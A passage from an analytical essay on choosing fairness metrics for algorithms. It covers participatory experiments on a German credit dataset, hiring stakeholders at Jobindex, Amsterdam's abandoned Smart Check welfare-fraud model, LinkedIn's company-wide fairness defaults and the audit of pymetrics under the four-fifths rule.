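In a later experiment, described in *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let people apply metrics to any feature in the same German data set, including whether someone had a telephone and what the loan was for. Participants worked alone for nearly two hours. They chose the features the model shouldn't discriminate on, picked or invented a metric for each one, and set the maximum unfairness they would accept.

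The 26 people in the analysis produced 128 feature-metric pairs. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a custom definition 28 times, equal opportunity 20 times, conditional statistical parity and consistency 18 times each, and equalized odds 10 times. Only six people used the same metric for every feature. One participant used a different metric for each of four features, including equal opportunity for foreign workers and conditional statistical parity for gender.

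| | Usual expert practice, according to Luo and colleagues | The 26 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Features in this data set | Age, gender and foreign worker status | About six each; 19 of the 20 features chosen at least once |
| Choice of metric | Often one metric for every feature, commonly statistical parity | Usually two or more metrics; never statistical parity |
| Unfairness tolerated | 10% or 20% | Mostly below 6% |

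The expert column comes from earlier research because no experts did the same task. Experts given two hours and the same software might have chosen differently than they usually do.

The difference between the experts' and participants' thresholds is probably less clear than it looks. The experts' 20% comes from the four-fifths rule, which applies to the ratio of two rates, while the participants' limits on group metrics apply to the difference between two rates. If a bank approved 10% of one group and 7% of another, the 3-point gap would be within a 5-point limit. But the second rate is only 70% of the first, so the bank would fail the four-fifths rule, even though 20% looks looser than 5 points.

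The participants' broader choice of features may be more useful to developers. Fifteen participants worried about the telephone feature, which experts rarely check, and one called its use in a credit rating "nonsense". A developer who heard this might ask why the model used it at all.

Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people but excluded four from the analysis. These four cared whether the model used the right information to judge who could afford a loan, not whether its results were equal. Excluding them made sense for a study of fair outcomes, but a bank that consulted its customers couldn't ignore those who shared this view.

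### Many sides in hiring

The participants in the two credit experiments all took the position of credit applicants. Groups with different interests may disagree about whom the system should be fair to. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* draws on 40 interviews about software that suggests candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. The interviewees were 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, 9 job seekers and representatives of 5 companies.

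Most participants thought fairness meant judging people by their qualifications and ignoring characteristics such as age and gender, but they disagreed about what counts as a qualification. One sales employee included fitting in with a company's culture, which could easily favor people who resemble the current staff. Two sales managers also wanted fairness for small companies, which they thought should reach the same candidates as large ones. Several job seekers wanted an explanation when a company turned them down, which selection rates don't measure.

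The researchers, one of whom worked at Jobindex, combined the views about job seekers into a single definition, which says that all qualified candidates for a job should have the same probability of being shown to recruiters, being contacted or applying, regardless of their sensitive characteristics. They classed this as individual fairness, but it also implies equal opportunity, because if every qualified person has the same chance, so does every group of qualified people.

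The definition is stricter than it sounds. One employee described finding 30 qualified candidates on the first page of results and never contacting the equally qualified people on the second. If there were 60 such candidates, equal probability would give each a 50% chance of being contacted, while a fixed ranking gives the first 30 a 100% chance and the rest none. To meet the definition, Jobindex would have to vary the order or hold a lottery, and it isn't clear that the interviewees wanted that. The definition also leaves open who is qualified, which was the interviewees' main disagreement.

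### Misunderstandings and impossible requests

People can't express their values through a metric they misunderstand. Nine of the 26 people in the later credit experiment said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. Luo and colleagues reply that everyone completed the tasks, and that the researchers could verify participants' understanding by listening to them think aloud.

That is a reasonable check, but it may have missed some mistakes. One participant wrongly thought that a model satisfying either consistency or counterfactual fairness would also satisfy the other. A model with a lower cutoff for women could treat most women the same as the applicants most similar to them, who might also be women, and still change its decision if an applicant's gender changed. A short quiz with right and wrong answers would have caught this mistake.

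Counterfactual fairness, the most popular metric, may also protect people less than they expected. The software tested it by changing one feature, such as age, and leaving everything else the same. A model that doesn't use age passes automatically, even if it uses other information that is closely related to age. The bank in the loan example could pass this way without changing its approval rates. Some participants might have been happy with that result, but the researchers didn't ask them.

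Most custom definitions combined existing metrics, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness, and the software couldn't turn them into formulas. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers could weight the metrics, prioritize some over others, or require the model to satisfy all of them. Where the metrics conflict, a chart could show which compromises are possible. The three methods are workable, but they can give different results, and a participant who asked for "both" metrics hasn't said which method to use.

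### Adding up the choices

Even if everyone understood the metrics perfectly, someone would have to combine their preferences, and the method can determine the result. If the 18 people in the negotiation trial had voted for their favorite metric, conditional statistical parity would have won with seven votes. But if they had voted on the type of fairness first, as Team 1 partly did, individual fairness would have won with nine votes, against seven for comparing subgroups such as young women and two for comparing whole groups. That would have eliminated conditional statistical parity, although 11 of the 18 ranked it above counterfactual fairness and only six ranked it below.

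Thresholds have the same problem. The six members of Team 2 would have tolerated gaps between subgroups of 0%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 30%. If the bank's model had a gap of 8%, it would be fair by the team's average (10%) but unfair by its median (7.5%), so whoever chose between the two would decide whether the bank had to change the model.

For teams that can't agree, Luo and colleagues suggest giving three points to each person's first choice, two to the second and one to the third. In their trial, conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. They are wary of this method because it tries to solve a partly social problem by technical means. For groups of hundreds or thousands, they suggest collecting preferences online and having representatives negotiate.

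The later paper also considers using the most popular metric for each feature and the most common threshold, but warns that this could build society's prejudices into the system. A small group with the most to lose could be outvoted on every feature. Another option is to use optimization to satisfy everyone's demands as far as possible, though the paper says such methods are still at an early stage. A developer would also have to decide how much weight to give each person's demands.

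### Different choices or better ones

None of these trials tested whether a group makes a better choice than a developer working alone. In the credit experiments, nobody rebuilt the model to follow the participants' choices, so we don't know who would have gained or lost a loan. The Danish researchers looked for metrics that matched people's views, but didn't test whether using those metrics would improve hiring. The trials do show that lay people's choices can differ greatly from the experts' defaults, so developers have good reason not to assume that the public shares their view of fairness.

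Some evidence suggests that discussion improves people's reasoning. One member of Team 1 realized only during the negotiation how hard it would be to explain what makes two applicants similar, and used this as an argument against consistency. In an earlier classroom trial in 2021, Hong Shen and colleagues tested the Value Cards, a set of cards about a model's performance, the people it might affect and the social values at stake. Computer science students used the cards to discuss which trade-offs to accept, and the researchers reported that the students got better at understanding metrics and weighing different people's interests. But the students had to imagine the views of the people affected, and understanding these issues better doesn't guarantee that they would build a better system.

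A fairer test would give the same cases to groups and to individual developers. If some cases had a clearly harmful option, researchers could count how often groups and individuals avoided it, without deciding which fairness definition is correct in general.

Curto and Comim would object that participation is a goal in itself, not just a means to better results. If affected people have a right to help decide, a developer should consult them even if the decision turns out no better. But people who don't know what a metric does can't use that right effectively, so researchers should still test whether participants understand what they are choosing.

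## Records of deployed systems

Outside such trials, some organizations have published records of projects in which a fairness definition changed the software. Amsterdam tried to spread wrongful welfare investigations evenly across groups, LinkedIn required a recommendation score to mean the same thing for women and men, and the hiring company pymetrics followed an American legal rule. Amsterdam's record is the most detailed. The city had removed a bias from its model, but the bias reappeared in the opposite direction during a pilot, and the city abandoned the model.

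### How Amsterdam chose a definition

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analyzes the model and its results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

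Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The inputs didn't include gender, nationality or age, but the city knew that other facts could stand in for them, so it compared the results for different groups.

The city chose to equalize the false positive share, the share of a whole group that is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should bear the same burden of them. It could have chosen statistical parity, equal false positive rates, or predictive parity, which means equal false discovery rates (the share of flags that are wrong). It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the efficiency of the predictions.

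This is a moral reason, and few of the interviewed practitioners could give one for their metrics. The four-component framework shows the assumptions behind it. Suppose a wrongful investigation counts as −1, every other outcome counts as 0, and there is no claim differentiator. A group's average utility is then minus its false positive share, so equality requires equal shares. This assumes that a justified investigation does no harm, even if it delays a payment over a paperwork error. If only people who have done nothing wrong have a claim to be left alone, the true outcome becomes the claim differentiator, and equality requires equal false positive rates instead.

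Another team at the City of Amsterdam did choose the false positive rate, for a model that helps staff decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate first. This team also wanted to avoid needless investigations. It worked through the Aequitas decision tree with the officials responsible for the model and decided that it cared most about people who had broken no rule. The two teams had nearly the same moral concern but chose metrics with different denominators.

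City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes the same tree and offers both metrics for systems that can hurt people. It notes that the false positive share is useful when a team lacks reliable counts of the cases it missed. This may have mattered for Smart Check, because experts rechecked only the applications that the model had flagged. The tree also sends teams that don't trust their labels to counterfactual fairness. The city admitted that its labels for Smart Check were open to subjective interpretation, so a strict answer would have ruled out all the error-based metrics. (The handbook itself needs careful reading. Its formula for equalized odds is actually the one for predictive parity.)

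### The same figures, opposite verdicts

In May 2022 the city tested its first version on about a year of recent applications. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
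| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

The model's flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was 70% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. As in the COMPAS dispute, different base rates help explain how both can be true. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that didn't need investigating. This is 40% for non-Dutch and 53% for Dutch applicants, so the base rates were about 60% and 47%.

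Lighthouse Reports sometimes calls the false positive share a false positive rate, which can hide how large the disparity is. Measured by the share, non-Dutch applicants were only 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the city had reached its goal and wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would still have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. The holiday-rental team, which accepted ratios of false positive rates between 0.8 and 1.25, would have classed this as discrimination.

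The difference between false positive shares and false positive rates matters less when base rates are low. More than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. With base rates of 7% and 5%, for example, equal false positive shares would produce false positive rates that differ by about 2%.

Lighthouse Reports also says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, which is a stronger claim than the impossibility results support. The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so two groups with equal values for both have equal false positive shares, whatever their base rates. The city's definition was therefore compatible with both statistical parity and the false discovery rate definition the city had rejected. When all three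 definitions are met, the false positive rates must be unequal if the base rates differ and the model makes any false positives.

The gaps between groups can all shrink even if they can't all disappear. Suppose a better model flagged 40% of each group, and 35% of the people it flagged in each group were flagged wrongly.

| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Better model |
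|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.3 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 11.8 |

All five gaps are smaller, although the gap in true positive rates has reversed direction. The city probably couldn't have narrowed all five by moving the cutoffs, because it would have needed more accurate predictions for Dutch applicants. A team that believes every improvement must make something else worse may stop looking for a better model.

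### Correcting the first model

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organizations rarely do before replacing a human process. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

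To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among those that hadn't, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model could learn between non-Western nationality and errors. Afterward, the two groups had almost the same false positive share.

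But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. These parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the city hadn't tested for this. It also didn't try to correct the gap between men and women. Choosing which groups to protect was as much a moral decision as choosing the metric, and it affected who benefited from the correction.

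### Who objected

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. The city presented the plan to the council in fall 2021 and, in response to its comments, used fewer variables and left out age. But the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate.

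Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave a smaller group worse off, such as migrant women in certain postal codes. He also questioned whether a government may use data on past behavior to judge what its citizens will do.

A different fairness metric would have satisfied neither the council nor de Zwart. Under Curto and Comim's proposed process, stakeholders can conclude at the start that nobody needs the system. Amsterdam accepted the council's advice on details but overruled it on whether to proceed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal like earlier Dutch ones. He may have been right, but if people can't reject a system, consulting them lets them influence its design without giving them much control over what happens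 to them.

Elected politicians had little say either. The city council learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

Officials may also misjudge what welfare recipients want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between slower decisions by people and faster decisions by AI with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients opposed the AI more than non-recipients did, and non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when paid for accurate guesses. The choices were hypothetical and concerned granting benefits, so opinions about fraud checks in Amsterdam could differ.

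### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers would have and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

De Koning said the team could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but in November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

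Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals the city had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that returning to a biased process is also a decision. He has a point, since the city held the model to a standard that its staff didn't meet. A letter from the City of Amsterdam (2020) to its council discussed how to prevent bias in handling welfare applications, but by mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

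The official record is less informative than the journalists' accounts. The Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as more accurate than staff and fairer on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry does not mention the results of the pilot.

*Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), from the Dutch research organization TNO, describes a newer 65-page guide for Dutch officials. The guide is broadly a checklist covering an algorithm's purpose, data, testing and accountability. It could prevent some of Smart Check's technical mistakes, but Amsterdam had already used impact assessments and bias tests. IJmker complained that the city had never settled political questions such as when profiling is justified, which she thought could not be answered by ticking a box.

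### What caused the failure

The choice of fairness metric probably wasn't the main reason Smart Check failed. Lighthouse Reports blames the excess flags on a cutoff that was too low. Problem cases were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applications, so the model overestimated how common they were. A higher cutoff could have reduced the number of flags under any fairness definition.

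The labels were a more serious problem because they came from past investigators, who may have treated groups differently. If investigators were too quick to confirm their suspicions about migrants, some wrongly flagged migrants would appear in the data as correctly flagged. The false positive share would look better for the people the city wanted to protect. The false positive rate depends on the same labels, so choosing it instead wouldn't have solved this problem.

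Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have gone too far, the pilot's applicants may have differed from earlier ones, and chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot wrongly flagged 120 of 800 men and, at a rate 22% higher, about 146 of 800 women. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

Changing only the test data greatly changed the holiday-rental model's fairness result. Its ratios of false positive rates were on average 0.40 away from equality on the most recent cases, but 0.16 away on a mixture of old and new cases. The recent cases had all started with a report from a citizen or rental platform, because the city had suspended its other ways of finding cases during the pandemic. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Part 3*, reducing the bias requires cases from other sources.

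The moral choices in Smart Check were which groups to correct for, how to count the harm of an investigation, and whether to score applicants at all. Training in moral philosophy might have helped officials make these choices, but it wouldn't have told them where to set the cutoff. The city's metric clearly helped in one way, by giving officials a definite reason to stop when the pilot went wrong.

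### LinkedIn's company-wide default

LinkedIn set default fairness definitions for the whole company so that its engineers wouldn't have to choose. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues argue that engineers can't know enough about every product's setting to make such consequential trade-offs.

When a LinkedIn system distributes something scarce, such as places in a recruiter's search results, people with the same score should have the same rate of good outcomes, whatever their group. LinkedIn calls this predictive parity, but it applies to every score, so it amounts to calibration within groups. When nothing is scarce, as when members browse job recommendations, the service must meet a minimum standard for each group. This requirement is close to sufficientarianism, which few fairness toolkits offer.

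Suppose women make up 20% of the people qualified for a job, and a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women. LinkedIn counts this as equal treatment if the scores are equally accurate for men and women. It has a separate "product equity" strategy for showing recruiters more women, which includes sending recruiters a message when women are underrepresented in their search.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that this default, which they call a conscious choice, can preserve the status quo and even harm underrepresented groups. For example, if members of a group have rarely used the site, the model has little evidence that they would be good matches, so a highly qualified member may never appear. As a remedy, they suggest using a small share of sessions, perhaps 5%, to show people whose fit the model can't yet predict well.

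LinkedIn's rule gives engineers clear instructions, but it still reflects the company's choice to put equal treatment ahead of equitable outcomes. Equal treatment is the default requirement for every model, while each product team decides what to do about equitable outcomes. Someone who thinks past discrimination explains why only 20% of the qualified people are women could reasonably want the priorities reversed.

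Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues tested the approach on People Also Viewed, which recommends profiles to members. Recommending women led to more new connections than recommending men with the same score, so the model underrated women. Methods that didn't add gender to the model reduced the gap in predictive parity from 13.3% to 10.7% at best. Adjusting the scores by gender eliminated the gap in offline tests.

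In an online experiment, the adjusted model increased activity on the recommended profiles by 2%. The share of connection requests that women accepted rose from 20% to 23%, and reports of unwanted requests fell slightly. Women's reply rate to messages fell from 31.3% to 30.6%. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues treat these response rates as a rough guide, since the two versions of the model could affect each other's results.

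LinkedIn adjusted women's and men's scores differently, and it considers this equal treatment because the scores now mean the same thing for both. This seems right, but the case was morally easy because the correction made the scores more accurate and also showed more women. The default would be harder to defend if the scores were already accurate and women still rarely appeared.

### The pymetrics audit and the four-fifths rule

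The startup pymetrics took its fairness definition from American employment guidelines. It offered employers a screening test in which applicants played 12 games. For each job, it trained a model to recognize applicants who played like the employer's best current workers. It then ran the model on more than 10,000 past players who had given their gender and ethnicity, and released it only if the groups' pass rates satisfied the four-fifths rule.

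Computer scientists from Northeastern University audited this process in 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that the code applied the rule correctly and that the models didn't use demographic data as inputs. The auditors tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the training data, and failed. The software didn't prevent employees from releasing an unchecked model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

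Before they started, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, how pymetrics measured it, or which groups it compared. They also didn't examine whether the games could predict job performance. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant that the university received before the auditors delivered their findings. Four pymetrics employees co-wrote the 2021 paper, but not the original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues. The auditors published their contract and kept the final say over what they wrote. Their work is good evidence that pymetrics did what it promised, but it doesn't show that the four-fifths rule was the right standard to use.

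pymetrics used the four-fifths rule mainly because American regulators had proposed it. Kelly Trindel of pymetrics said that compliance experts consider hiring fair only if it avoids both disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking procedure has unequal effects. This is a sensible legal standard for a company to follow. As a view of justice, though, the four-fifths rule is a loose form of statistical parity. It implies that ability gives an applicant no stronger claim to a job, and that a shortfall of up to a fifth is acceptable. The company could apply the rule without anyone there believing either claim.

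Checking only the legally protected groups can also miss disparities. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, black men and black women apply, and a model passes 60% of the white men and black women but 40% of the white women and black men. Men and women both pass at a rate of 50%, and so do black and white applicants, so the model satisfies the rule. Yet black men pass only two-thirds as often as white men. The auditors had agreed not to check such combinations because the regulator doesn't treat them as protected groups.

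There is still a good argument for relying on law, because a public rule has an authority that a developer's own moral view lacks, and outsiders can check whether a company follows it. But a rule doesn't have that authority everywhere people use it. The City of Amsterdam's holiday-rental team took an American guideline about hiring rates and applied it to false positive rates in Dutch housing enforcement. In the first post of its series, the team presents the American legal concepts as a useful way to think about bias. By the last post, it calls the rule "in the end a subjective decision". Amsterdam's handbook advises teams to set their own threshold for each use.

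Government policy on fairness can also change. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, the Trump administration has removed considerations of equity and fairness at the national level, including in technology. A company that uses a fairness definition only because regulators want it may have no reason to keep it after such a change.

### Systems without a public record

Few organizations publish this much about their choices. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French benefits agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias. The published records also depend on cooperation from the organizations they describe. LinkedIn reported on its own work, and pymetrics agreed to the limits of its audit. Amsterdam ran Lighthouse's tests itself for privacy reasons and couldn't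 fully reproduce its earlier results.

Three cases can't show how often organizations choose a fairness definition carefully, or whether a different definition would have worked better. None includes a comparison of teams with and without ethical training. A larger collection of records would help answer the first question. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) has asked ten municipalities for all their impact assessments and bias analyses of algorithms. Documents like these could show how many public bodies give any reason for the definition they use.
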